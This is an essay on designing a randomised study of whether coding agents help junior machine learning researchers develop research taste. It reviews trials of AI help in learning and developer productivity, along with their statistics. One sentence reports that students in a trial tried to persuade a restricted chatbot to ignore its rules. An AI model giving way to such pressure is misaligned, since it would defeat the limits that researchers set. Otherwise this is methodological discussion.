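# Designing a study to test whether AI-assisted juniors develop machine learning research taste faster

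## What research taste is and what the study would have to show

Research taste is the ability to choose problems worth solving, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from their results. Machine learning researchers regard it as one of the slowest research skills to learn, and most learned it while writing and debugging their own experiments. Junior researchers now often hand that work to a coding agent, an AI system that writes, edits and runs code from plain-language instructions. People in the field disagree about whether this makes taste develop faster or slower, and nobody seems to have published a measurement. A study that could settle this would compare two groups of juniors: an agent arm, whose members may have coding agents write and debug their experiments, and a hands-on arm, whose members do that work themselves. A natural place to run it is a fellowship,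 a mentored research programme of a few months for people entering the field.

The three-part definition comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark that scores the taste of AI systems. It separates taste from implementation, which covers writing code, debugging and running experiments. Other definitions are narrower. *Research Taste Exercises* (Olah, 2021) uses "taste" to mean roughly the ability to choose good problems, and *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) uses it to mean the judgment of which experiments are worth running before the results are known. The broad definition suits a study of juniors better, because agents could plausibly help with one part of taste and harm another, and a test of problem choice alone would miss that.

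An example of choosing problems comes from reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward. In a comment that Olah reprints, Arthur Allshire observed that much of the field was making slight changes to algorithms while the biggest improvements came from better simulators. A junior with taste would have asked what was holding the field back before picking an algorithm to adjust.

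One of Kanke's cases is a useful example of experiment design. AI agents proposed small experiments based on a recent paper, and several of these experiments tested whether a language model's own prediction errors harm its text generation more than random errors of the same size. Matching the sizes matters because otherwise a positive result might only show that large errors do more harm than small ones.

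The same case illustrates interpretation. Each proposal set a threshold for success in advance. Three required a difference of 5 percentage points and met it, while the fourth required 8 and fell short. Yet all three reviewers read all four results as support for the hypothesis. A junior who looked only at pass or fail would have dropped a well-supported idea in the fourth case because of where the threshold was set.

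### Two predictions about coding agents

BlueDot, an organisation that trains people for AI safety work, advises people with 30 hours for a project to let agents write all the code (*Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project*). It argues that taste "only develops through many iterations", and that every hour spent coding something an agent could produce in minutes is a lost iteration. Olah, writing before such agents existed, explained that researchers get only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year because testing an idea often takes months. If agents cut those months to weeks, researchers should get much more feedback. Even critics partly agree. In *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, Feng and Liu (2026) expect agents to cut literature surveys, data processing and the rebuilding of earlier methods from weeks to days, so that researchers can pursue more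 ideas and abandon dead ends sooner.

But Feng and Liu also clearly state the opposite prediction. They argue that friction builds research skill. A doctoral student who spends weeks reimplementing a baseline (the existing method that a new one has to beat) learns what can go wrong in a codebase. Taste comes from having seen enough work up close to know what is good, and a student who delegates implementation, debugging and analysis from the start never gets that exposure. Karamanis (2026), in *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us*, makes the same argument from astrophysics: "The failures are the curriculum." A researcher may discover only years later which afternoon of debugging taught them something fundamental about their data, so nobody can tell in advance which drudgery will be useful. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific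 Research*, connect this to desirable difficulties, the psychologists' term for obstacles that slow learning at first but make the knowledge last.

Agents might also do harm in a way that has little to do with debugging. *outrunning your headlights*, an essay by a bioinformatics researcher, observes that building an analysis used to take real effort, which forced people to ask whether the analysis made sense. Agents remove that effort, and with it the pressure to ask. The essay's remedy is to form a strong opinion about the result before each run. If this is the true mechanism, a junior could delegate every line of code and lose nothing, provided they kept making predictions, whereas if Karamanis is right, predictions alone would not be enough.

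Both camps believe that taste grows from feedback, but they disagree about where that feedback comes from. BlueDot thinks it comes from an experiment's result. Feng and Liu, and Karamanis, think much of it comes earlier, from error messages and odd-looking raw numbers. Neither side has measured this, and both views have weaknesses. BlueDot tells juniors to check an agent's code by asking the same model for a summary and questioning it until they feel confident. But a novice may not know which questions to ask, and an experiment with an undetected bug gives feedback that is worse than none. The hands-on view is weak because a lot of debugging concerns mismatched software versions and file paths, and it is hard to see what that teaches anyone about choosing a problem.

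### Three meanings of "faster"

"Faster" can mean more taste gained per calendar month, per experiment completed, or per hour of effort. AI-assisted juniors could be faster by one measure and slower by another, as some invented numbers show.

Suppose a fellowship lasts three months and its members score 50 points on a test of taste when they arrive. In the hands-on arm, each experiment takes 80 hours, 48 of them spent on code, so juniors complete six experiments in 480 hours. In the agent arm, agents do the 48 hours of coding, so juniors complete 15 experiments in the same time. Suppose also that a hands-on junior gains 2 points per experiment, while an agent-arm junior, who skips the debugging, gains only 1. In the last column, the agent-arm juniors also spend 12 hours per experiment checking the agent's code, and they work late to keep up the pace.

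| | Hands-on arm | Agent arm | Agent arm with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 480 | 480 | 660 |
| Experiments completed | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| Total gain in points | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Gain per month | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Gain per experiment | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gain per 100 hours | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.3 |

The agent arm improves more per month but less per experiment, and whether it improves more per hour depends on how much supervision the agents need. So BlueDot and its critics could both be right. Debugging might teach exactly what Feng and Liu believe it teaches, and juniors with agents might still have developed more taste by the end of the fellowship.

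Total gain is the number of experiments multiplied by the gain from each, so the agent arm gains more per month whenever its advantage in experiments (here 15 to 6, or a factor of 2.5) is larger than its disadvantage in learning per experiment (here a factor of 2). The first ratio depends on how much of a junior's time goes into coding, because agents don't shorten the time spent reading, thinking or waiting for a training run to finish. If coding took only 30 of the 80 hours, agents would raise the count from 6 experiments to 9.6, for a gain of 9.6 points against 12, and the agent arm would gain less per month as well as per experiment. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives some idea of the possible scale. In a March 2026 poll of 130 members of the company's research teams, the median respondent estimated about four times as much output with its strongest model as with no AI, which Anthropic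 considers somewhat too high. But the respondents were working professionals, and more output does not necessarily mean more experiments that teach something.

A fellowship has a fixed length, so gain per month is the natural main measure. Gain per hour corrects for one arm working longer than the other. Gain per experiment is relevant to how taste develops, and it also matters when computing time is scarce, since an experiment that takes almost no human time still occupies expensive chips. It is the least reliable of the three measures because agents change the kind of experiments people run as well as the number, and fifteen quick checks may not be comparable with six careful studies.

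### Performance with the tool and learning without it

Karamanis imagines two doctoral students in his essay. Alice spends a year building an analysis herself, while Bob has an agent read the papers, debug the code and write the text. Each publishes one solid paper, and their supervisor cannot tell their weekly updates apart. The difference appears only when Bob loses the agent. Alice can look at a plot and see that something is wrong with it, but Bob is no more capable than he was on his first day. Karamanis stipulates that Bob learned nothing, whereas a study would have to find out whether that is true. The example still shows why the quality of finished work cannot answer the question, because it measures how well people perform with a tool rather than what they have learned to do without it.

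AI help can quickly increase what people produce while reducing how well they understand it. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI help more than doubled how much of a programming task people completed, while the median share of questions they answered correctly about the resulting code fell from 100% to 87.5%. Feng and Liu call for a controlled study of research with agents, but the outcomes they propose are time to completion, quality under blind review, factual errors and novelty. These all measure the work produced, so Alice and Bob would score the same.

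Another problem with measuring taste while the agent is switched on is that the agent may have better taste than the junior. The strongest model that Jaffe and Sherburn tested matched their human experts' results with less than half the computing time. A junior who passed every question to such a model could score like an expert without exercising any judgment. Both arms therefore need an unaided test, which measures judgment without any AI help. They have to take it under the same conditions, because if only one arm had help, the gap in scores would combine the effect of that help with any difference in learning. The test should also ask for judgments rather than code, since the hands-on arm could otherwise win through extra programming practice instead of better taste.

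One objection is that nobody will ever have to work without the tool. BlueDot tells its readers that AI will code faster than they do for the rest of their lives, however much they practise. Castellacci and colleagues consider the precedent of calculators and statistical software, which did not end mathematical reasoning or quantitative judgment. They doubt the comparison because a calculator takes over a narrow procedure, while generative AI takes over writing, analysis and forming hypotheses, which are the substance of a researcher's training. Karamanis adds that someone has to catch the agent's mistakes. That argument gets weaker as models improve, but the one in Heidari and Mohseni's *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) does not. They assume that AI is better than people at the core tasks of science and still want researchers to keep the skills to challenge its results,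 because a community without those skills has no independent check on the systems it relies on.

The reply is persuasive if the aim is to predict how useful a junior will be in next year's job. An aided test measures how well a person judges research with the tools they will actually have. The researchers would also need to give the agent the same test alone, because only the difference between the two scores shows what the person adds. An unaided test measures how much judgment the person has acquired. This is what BlueDot's claim is about, since it recommends agents as a way for juniors to build taste. The fact that juniors will always have an agent to write code is no evidence that they are building taste. A good study would run both tests and treat the unaided one as the main result.

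### What a fair comparison needs

The easiest study to run would test juniors who already use agents heavily and compare them with juniors who do not. Its weakness is selection, meaning that existing differences between the groups can be mistaken for an effect of the treatment. Angelini and Lyrvall (2026), in *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, analysed a survey of 3,785 doctoral students in the sciences and medicine and found that those who used AI more often were less likely to belong to the group that was uncomfortable with AI across all research tasks. A comparison of users with non-users therefore compares people with different attitudes to research work, and perhaps with different patience, ambition or programming experience. We can't know in advance which way these differences would bias the result.

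Randomisation deals with selection by letting chance decide who joins which arm. Ambitious people, good programmers and people with attentive mentors then end up in both arms in roughly equal numbers, as do people who differ in ways nobody thought to measure. In small groups, chance can still produce a sizeable gap between the arms.

Researchers measure the size of a gap between two groups with an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation describes how widely individual scores spread around their average. In the invented fellowship, the hands-on arm finishes with an average of 62 points and the agent arm with 65. If the standard deviation is 10, then *d* = (65 − 62) / 10 = 0.3, and the average member of the agent arm scores higher than about 62% of the hands-on arm. That would be a worthwhile gain from three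 months of training, but a small study could easily miss it. With 20 people in each arm and no true difference, chance alone would put the two averages 3 or more points apart about one time in three.

A study of this kind faces three main obstacles. The first is selection, which randomisation removes wherever a programme is willing to assign people by chance. The second is unequal project difficulty. If one fellow inherits clean data and a question with a clear answer, while another spends two months on an idea that was never going to work, their finished projects reflect the assignment more than their judgment. Randomisation spreads this luck across both arms, but each individual's result is still noisy. The third is that agents may lead people to attempt more ambitious projects. The agent arm's projects would then be harder because of the treatment itself, and comparing finished projects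 could make that arm look worse.

The remaining obstacle is that taste matures slowly. A junior can find out within days whether they misread a plot, but learning whether they chose a good problem takes months at best. Karamanis expects the difference between Alice and Bob to show five years on, when they choose their own problems and supervise their own students. A fellowship ends long before that, and its final test has a fair chance of detecting changes in how people design and interpret experiments but a much poorer chance of detecting changes in how they choose problems. A tie after three months would therefore not refute the long-run version of the hands-on prediction.

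## Randomised trials of AI help in learning to code

No trial has measured research taste, but researchers have run several randomised trials on programming, which is the work that juniors delegate to agents. If doing that work teaches juniors something that delegating it does not, the difference should appear first in what they know about code. The trials' results conflict, and much of the conflict seems to come from differences in the tools, control groups and tests.

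### Learning a new library with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, hired 52 programmers through a crowd-work platform and gave a random half of them an AI assistant. All of them used Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming, in which a program works on other jobs while one waits. Anthropic, whose fellowship supported the research, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

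Participants had 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and writing a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Both groups had instructions and web search. The AI group also had a chat assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and would write a complete solution on request. The researchers told participants to work as fast as they could and warned them that a quiz would follow. The quiz, taken without AI, had 14 questions worth 27 points in total and covered finding bugs, reading code and explaining the library's concepts. Shen and Tamkin left out code writing so that syntax errors would not affect the scores, since anyone can look up syntax.

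The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average. Anthropic reports averages of 50% and 67%, a gap of 17 percentage points, although 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15. The effect size was *d* = 0.738, so the average AI user scored below about 77% of the other group. The *p*-value was 0.010, meaning that if the assistant made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in a hundred. The size of the effect is much less certain. With 26 people in each group, a rough 95% confidence interval for *d* runs from 0.2 to 1.3.

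The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.391). This comparison slightly understates the time saved with AI, because four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

Karamanis, and Feng and Liu, would have predicted this result, and the screen recordings also fit their explanation. The median participant hit three errors without AI and one with it. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding Trio, for instance calling a function without telling the program to wait for its result. The quiz gap was widest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin conclude that people who fixed their own errors probably learned from them. That is plausible, but they had not planned the breakdown by question type in advance. The trial also randomised access to AI rather than the number of errors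 people hit, so other differences between the groups, such as time spent actively coding, may have contributed to the gap.

### Six patterns of use

Shen and Tamkin also watched the recordings to see how people used the assistant, and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six patterns.

| Pattern | What participants did | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
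| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | Began with questions, ended by delegating | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Iterative debugging | Had the AI repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

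Weighted by group size, the twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the participants without AI. The twelve in the bottom three averaged about 33%. These averages suggest, but don't establish, that AI doesn't impair learning as long as people ask it to explain things.

The table can't support that, because participants chose their own patterns. Someone who half understands asynchronous programming can ask a conceptual question and write the code alone, while someone who is lost asks for the code. Iterative debugging is the clearest case, because people who don't understand a library get stuck and ask the assistant to fix things. Their confusion could explain both the behaviour and the score of 24%. Comparing the twelve high scorers with the whole group without AI is also misleading, because that group had its own curious and careful members, who might have scored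 above 69% if taken separately. The 86% comes from two people. Anthropic says the analysis does not establish a causal link between the patterns and learning.

To learn what a pattern of AI use does, researchers have to assign it. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) describes a trial that did roughly this in an introductory programming course. In week 8, the researchers randomly assigned students one of four lessons on using AI, then tested them about six weeks later in a pencil-and-paper final exam. The brief instruction moved students towards prompts aimed at learning. A fellowship could test the remedy in *outrunning your headlights* by telling a random half of its agent arm to predict each result before running an experiment.

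### A coding agent against a restricted chatbot

With a chat assistant, users have to fit the code into the program themselves. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent that edited users' files directly and offered each change for approval. In the study, 54 computer science students had 50 minutes to build a web version of a tic-tac-toe variant played on a 5×5 board. Half used the agent, and the other half used a chatbot that had no access to their code. The chatbot answered questions about syntax, gave generic snippets a few lines long, and refused to write parts of the game. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

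The students then answered 12 questions about their own program without being able to open it. Nobody had told them this was coming. Agent users had built more accurate games in less time, but they understood them less well (*d* above 0.80, *p* below 0.002). The gap varied a great deal with the type of question:

| Question | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which names and functions appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
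| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen to the game if this code changed? | 74% | 75% |

The last row is the most relevant to taste, since predicting the effect of a change is closer to designing an experiment than recognising a line of code is. The agent users did just as well on these questions. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that people working with an agent still learn how a program behaves without learning how the code produces that behaviour. If the second explanation is right, it is good news for BlueDot. But with 27 students in each group, the study could have missed a real gap of 15 points in either direction.

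Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to add features to their own game using only the chatbot. The two groups did about equally well. Agent users understood their code less but started from better code, and in the researchers' statistical model these two effects nearly cancel out. A test of what people have learned should therefore start both arms from the same material, so that juniors don't get credit for their agent's work.

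Balepur and colleagues decided against a control group with no AI because people break such bans. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the no-AI group used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another platform, where they could check screen recordings.

Cheating on this scale is hard to correct afterwards. The usual approach, intention-to-treat, compares people by their assigned arm, whatever they then did. If 35% of a hands-on arm secretly worked like the agent arm, a true effect of 0.74 would appear as roughly 0.48. Excluding the cheats would not fix this, because people who obey a tedious rule probably differ from people who don't. A ban also deters anyone who refuses to work without AI.

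A restricted chatbot gives the control group less reason to cheat. It also makes the comparison cleaner, because both groups type requests to an AI and differ mainly in who writes the code, which is the difference the hands-on camp cares about. Feng and Liu object to delegating implementation, and asking what an error message means doesn't count as that.

The drawback is that such a trial no longer compares AI with no AI. If the chatbot's explanations help people learn, the gap between the groups will be larger than it would be if the comparison group worked alone. The restriction also annoys people: five students tried to persuade the chatbot to ignore its rules, and one called it "totally useless". Researchers can tolerate this in a two-hour trial, but during a three-month fellowship an annoyed fellow can open an agent on another laptop.

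### What separates harmful designs from helpful ones

Both of those trials found harm, but the wider evidence on programming courses averages near zero. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of learning with 1,069 participants and found an average effect of 0.14, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.47. The effect was −0.06 where the final test barred AI and 0.76 where it allowed AI. This difference strongly supports using an unaided test. The results also leave open the possibility that some designs help and others harm.

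*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024, later published in PNAS) compared two designs of AI help. Nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey attended four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam without help. During practice, some classes had only books and notes. Others had GPT Base, a plain chat interface to GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, in which the model was given the correct solutions and common mistakes and instructed to give hints without revealing the answer.

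GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. On the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than students who had practised with books alone, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the books group. The 17% figure makes the drop look larger than it was, because the exam was hard and the control group averaged only 32%. The effect size was about 0.2, far smaller than in Shen and Tamkin's study.

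Wrong answers were probably not the main reason GPT Base users learned less. GPT Base solved only about half the practice problems correctly, but its logical errors had no clear effect on users' scores on the matching exam questions. Bastani and colleagues think students used it as a crutch, and their most common message to it was "What is the answer?" Agent users in Balepur and colleagues' trial reported understanding their code less well, but the GPT Base students did not believe they had learned less, so a fellowship should not rely on its fellows' own sense of how much they are learning.

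GPT Tutor prevented the harm but produced no gain. A larger trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), did find a gain. It included 7,200 students in 55 classes on subjects such as statistics and machine learning. Instructors designed their own AI tools, and classes got them either immediately or a term later, by random assignment. Many instructors built coaches that ask questions, tutors for exam practice or simulated clients to interview, and most made students attempt a problem before seeing an answer. The tools raised students' scores on supervised exams by 0.32 standard deviations, or 0.26 when the researchers analysed class averages.

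The second figure is safer because the class averages include every student. The student-level data leave out students in the AI classes who did not agree to share their scores, and who may well have been weaker. Even 0.26 has a wide confidence interval, from 0.02 to 0.51. The researchers were right to exclude ten classes whose exams did not reliably prevent AI use, but they decided this after seeing the problem rather than registering it in advance. We also can't tell from the trial which designs worked, or how much of the gain came from instructors rethinking their courses.

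Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI can help learning even without teaching safeguards. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay about it, and let a random half use ordinary ChatGPT. On an unaided test straight afterwards, the AI group scored 0.28 standard deviations higher. A week later they were still 0.21 ahead, although chance could explain the later gap more easily (*p* = 0.068).

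A plain chatbot helped here but hurt in Shen and Tamkin's trial. The subjects differ, but the incentives probably matter more. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told people to hurry, while Contractor and Reyes told students that their task was to learn and rewarded correct test answers with lottery tickets. Contractor and Reyes's two groups spent about the same total time, but the AI group spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. Most users asked ChatGPT to explain things. The few who had it write for them handed in better essays that day, but their advantage was gone when they wrote without it a week later. Again, students chose how to use the AI rather than being assigned a way to use it.

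So the safeguard may matter less than whether learners still do the thinking that the test will require. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), a small trial with 54 participants, all three groups had AI help, and the group whose version included a workbench for running and debugging code gained most on unseen problems a week later. AI can also choose the work and leave the learner to do it. In an interview for the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Hamsa Bastani and Angel Chung describe giving two groups the same AI tutor and personalising the order of questions for one, which raised final exam scores by about 0.15 standard deviations.

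An off-the-shelf coding agent is closest to GPT Base, because it is built to deliver finished work. Unlike crowd workers, though, fellows want to become researchers, and mentors question them about their results. A study has to state what it told participants in the agent arm to do and what it rewarded, because it could find harm if the programme rewards quick output but none if the programme rewards understanding.

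### Objections to the trials

Goedecke, a software engineer, points out in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, a critique of Shen and Tamkin, that GPT-4o was already old when they ran their study. But it could already write complete solutions to both tasks, so a stronger model would have given no more help to participants who delegated the work. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm than chat because users have even less to do. Balepur and colleagues' result fits that expectation, though they also used an older model. Neither trial can show what happens when an agent is good enough to run a whole experiment and the junior's job changes from writing code to deciding what to run next.

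Goedecke's complaint about speed is partly right. About half the AI group retyped some or all of the assistant's code instead of pasting it, and Goedecke calculates that the AI users who didn't retype were 25% faster. Excluding the retypers breaks the randomisation, because participants chose whether to retype. Still, nobody retypes code when working with an agent, so the lack of a speed gain in the trial is weak evidence about agents.

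A quiz taken minutes after a task might also measure short-term memory. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested 55 first-year students twice on what they remembered of three short C programs. Students who had used ChatGPT scored 41% immediately and 39% after 48 hours, compared with 53% and 52% for students who had used only web search. The gap did not close over the two days, but that is a short time compared with a research career, and the students answered the same questions both times.

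The objection that participants used AI only briefly is harder to answer. Shen and Tamkin studied a single session, which they name as a limitation. Li and colleagues covered whole terms, but the tools were designed for teaching. Over months, people might learn to use an agent well or drift towards delegating the work to it, as four of Shen and Tamkin's participants did within half an hour.

The most important objection concerns the time that AI saves. Goedecke, like BlueDot, argues that completing more tasks can make up for learning less from each. Shen and Tamkin cut the number of tasks from five in their early pilots to two, partly so that AI users would not meet more concepts just by finishing more work. That makes sense for measuring how much a task teaches, but the extra tasks are the benefit that BlueDot promises. Their result therefore gives almost no evidence about how much people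 learn per month when they use AI.

In Bergh and Vassar's trial, the ChatGPT group spent 16 minutes on the programs and the web search group spent 24. Dividing the first quiz score by the time spent gives 2.5 percentage points per minute with ChatGPT and 2.2 with web search. This measure is crude because part of each score reflects what students already knew, but it is enough to show that a group can learn less from a task without learning more slowly. None of these trials let people spend the saved time on another problem. A fellowship would, because its members keep working until it ends.

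### From knowledge of code to research taste

These trials bear most on one part of taste, interpretation. A junior who cannot tell when code is wrong will sometimes treat a bug as a discovery. Suppose a model scores far better than expected because some of the test questions were in its training data. Someone who has spent days fixing data pipelines may suspect this at once, while someone who has only read an agent's summaries may take the score as a real improvement. The gap in debugging that Shen and Tamkin found is a reason to expect the hands-on arm to do better on questions of this kind, so an unaided test should include some.

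The gap would probably be smaller in a study of research taste. Shen and Tamkin tested the seven concepts that their tasks had just taught, which should produce a large effect, whereas taste is further from the daily work of coding. Small pilots can also overstate the effect. Shen and Tamkin's last pilot, with 20 people, gave an effect size of 1.7, and their main study gave less than half of that.

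The trials provide no evidence on whether AI help makes people better or worse at choosing problems and experiments, because the participants never chose any. The researchers picked the library, the game and the list of requirements, and every task, such as writing a timer that prints each second, had a known solution. BlueDot expects juniors to develop taste by seeing how their own ideas turn out, but the participants in these trials did not test ideas of their own.

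## METR's developer trials and the problem of working without AI

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran two trials in which experienced developers brought their own work. The trials measured speed rather than learning and did not recruit juniors. They are still useful for planning a fellowship study because METR had to get people to do real work without AI, and it has described in detail how that became harder.

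### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers had spent an average of five years on large open-source projects. Each listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The developers reported their own working time and usually recorded their screens.

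Because the task list was set in advance, using AI could not change what counted as a task. Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or code submissions, which can rise simply because AI writes longer code or people split their work into smaller pieces. In the raw averages, tasks took 34% longer with AI, but the tasks randomly assigned to that condition happened to be slightly harder. Using the forecasts to adjust for this difference reduced the figure to 19%.

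Across 246 tasks, AI slowed these developers down by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had forecast that it would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. They were wrong even about the direction of the effect, which is one more reason not to rely on fellows' own sense of their progress.

The developers mostly kept to the rules. The researchers checked 54 recordings of tasks without AI and found AI use in three (6%), at least one of them apparently accidental. That is far below the 35% in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, perhaps because METR paid $150 an hour and barred AI for only half of the work. Even so, one developer later said they probably wouldn't take part again because they didn't want to give up AI on half their tasks.

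### How the design broke down

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. By February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues had concluded that these data gave an unreliable signal of how much AI was helping (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026).

METR has since tried other kinds of evidence. Respondents to a METR survey (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR suspects these figures are too high. Its own staff gave the lowest answers of any subgroup, perhaps because they remembered the gap between perceived and measured speed. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone used AI to make the same model-training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned each person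 either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight.

| Evidence from METR | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | AI against no AI | 19% more time (from 2% to 39% more) |
| Second trial, returning developers | AI against no AI | 18% less time (from 38% less to 9% more) |
| Second trial, new developers | AI against no AI | 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more) |
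| Survey, for March 2026 | People's own estimates | 2 times the value |
| Fixed-task pilot, November 2026 | Newer model against older model | 1.8 times as fast |

The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025 and is weak evidence about current agents. METR thinks its second trial underestimated the speed-up because some developers and tasks were missing from it. Developers with the highest hopes for AI increasingly declined to join. Of those who did join, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

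A fellowship would face the same refusals, but nobody could say which way they would bias a study of taste. METR can infer that its missing developers and tasks were probably the ones AI would have sped up most. Juniors who refuse to give up their agents might be the ones who learn most from running extra experiments, or the ones who have delegated so much that they can no longer work without an agent.

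People who leave after random assignment cause a different problem, because they make the two groups unlike each other. In METR's second trial, some developers were less likely to finish tasks that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Suppose the invented fellowship has 20 people in each arm, and if everyone stayed, the hands-on arm would average 62 points on the final test and the agent arm 65. If four hands-on fellows who would have averaged 52 quit because they hate working without agents, the remaining 16 average 64.5, and the agent arm's lead shrinks from 3 points to 0.5. The researchers should therefore test everyone they randomised, and pay those who left to come back for the test.

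### Why a study of learning has to randomise people

METR randomised tasks rather than developers, so each developer worked both with and without AI. A fast developer is fast in both conditions, so differences between people mostly cancel out, and 16 people were enough for a usable estimate. This works for speed because each task has its own finishing time, which depends little on whether the developer had AI for the previous task.

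However, what people learn on one task carries over to the next. Suppose a junior debugs a data pipeline by hand on Monday and finds that test questions have leaked into the training data. On Tuesday, working with an agent, they see a suspiciously high score and recognise the problem at once, because of what they learned on the hands-on task. At the end of the fellowship they take a single test of taste, and nobody can divide the score between the two ways of working. Every other junior has also done about half of their tasks each way, so there is no comparison group that worked in only one way.

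Researchers could get around this for narrow facts, for instance by asking about a library that a person encountered in only one task. But a good researcher's taste is useful because it carries over from one project to the next. Measurements of speed may also become misleading eventually. Becker and colleagues point out that developers who spend a long time with AI may get worse at working without it, which would make AI appear to speed them up when their unaided work had slowed down.

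Each junior therefore has to stay in one arm throughout. METR lists this design among its own alternatives, but warns that more people will refuse to join because they risk losing AI completely rather than for half their tasks. It also warns that the study will lose statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect. Under this design, METR's 16 developers would have produced only 16 final scores, eight in each arm, and the 95% confidence interval for *d* would have extended about one standard deviation in each direction.

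It is also hard to keep the arms separate when fellows share an office, because a hands-on fellow can ask a friend to run a bug past their agent. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of trials of AI help. They list this kind of interference and the choice of control group among the problems that standard remedies don't adequately solve. They also warn that models may change during a study. Freezing the model version would prevent that, but if a much better model came out in week five, fellows would have another reason to break the rules.

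### What non-compliance does to the result

An intention-to-treat comparison, by assigned arm, keeps the benefit of randomisation but dilutes the effect when people don't keep to their arm.

Suppose that using an agent truly improves test scores by *d* = 0.3. In the agent arm, 90% of people use one, and in the hands-on arm 40% do so as well. The assignment has then changed what only 50 people in every 100 do:

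measured effect = true effect × (use in the agent arm − use in the hands-on arm) = 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.15

The measured effect is half the true one, so detecting it as reliably means halving the random error. That takes four times as many people, because random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The table shows how many people each arm would need for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% threshold.

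| Use in agent arm | Use in hands-on arm | Measured *d* | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.30 | 175 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.24 | 270 |
| 90% | 40% | 0.15 | 700 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.06 | 4,400 |

The formula treats agent use as all or nothing, but a hands-on fellow who uses an agent for one afternoon dilutes the result much less than one who uses it every day.

Researchers who know both rates of use can undo the dilution by dividing 0.15 by 0.5. But this doubles the uncertainty as well as the estimate, so it does not make up for a small sample. The corrected figure also applies only to fellows whose behaviour the assignment changed, not to those who would have used agents in either arm.

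The diluted figure is the right one for a fellowship director considering a ban on agents, because some real fellows would ignore the ban. Someone who wants to know whether debugging builds taste needs the undiluted effect, and so has to find ways to keep the two arms behaving differently.

### Restrictions, logs and pay

A study could restrict the tools but still give the hands-on arm some help, such as the chatbot that Balepur and colleagues gave their control group. It would then estimate the effect of delegating code to an agent instead of writing it with limited AI help. METR's fixed-task pilot avoided the problem of working without AI by letting everyone use a strong model. That design estimates how much more a newer model helps than an older one. It would be nearly useless for testing the hands-on view, because juniors in both groups could delegate all their debugging. METR also suggests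 shorter, more intensive experiments to improve compliance, but taste develops too slowly for those.

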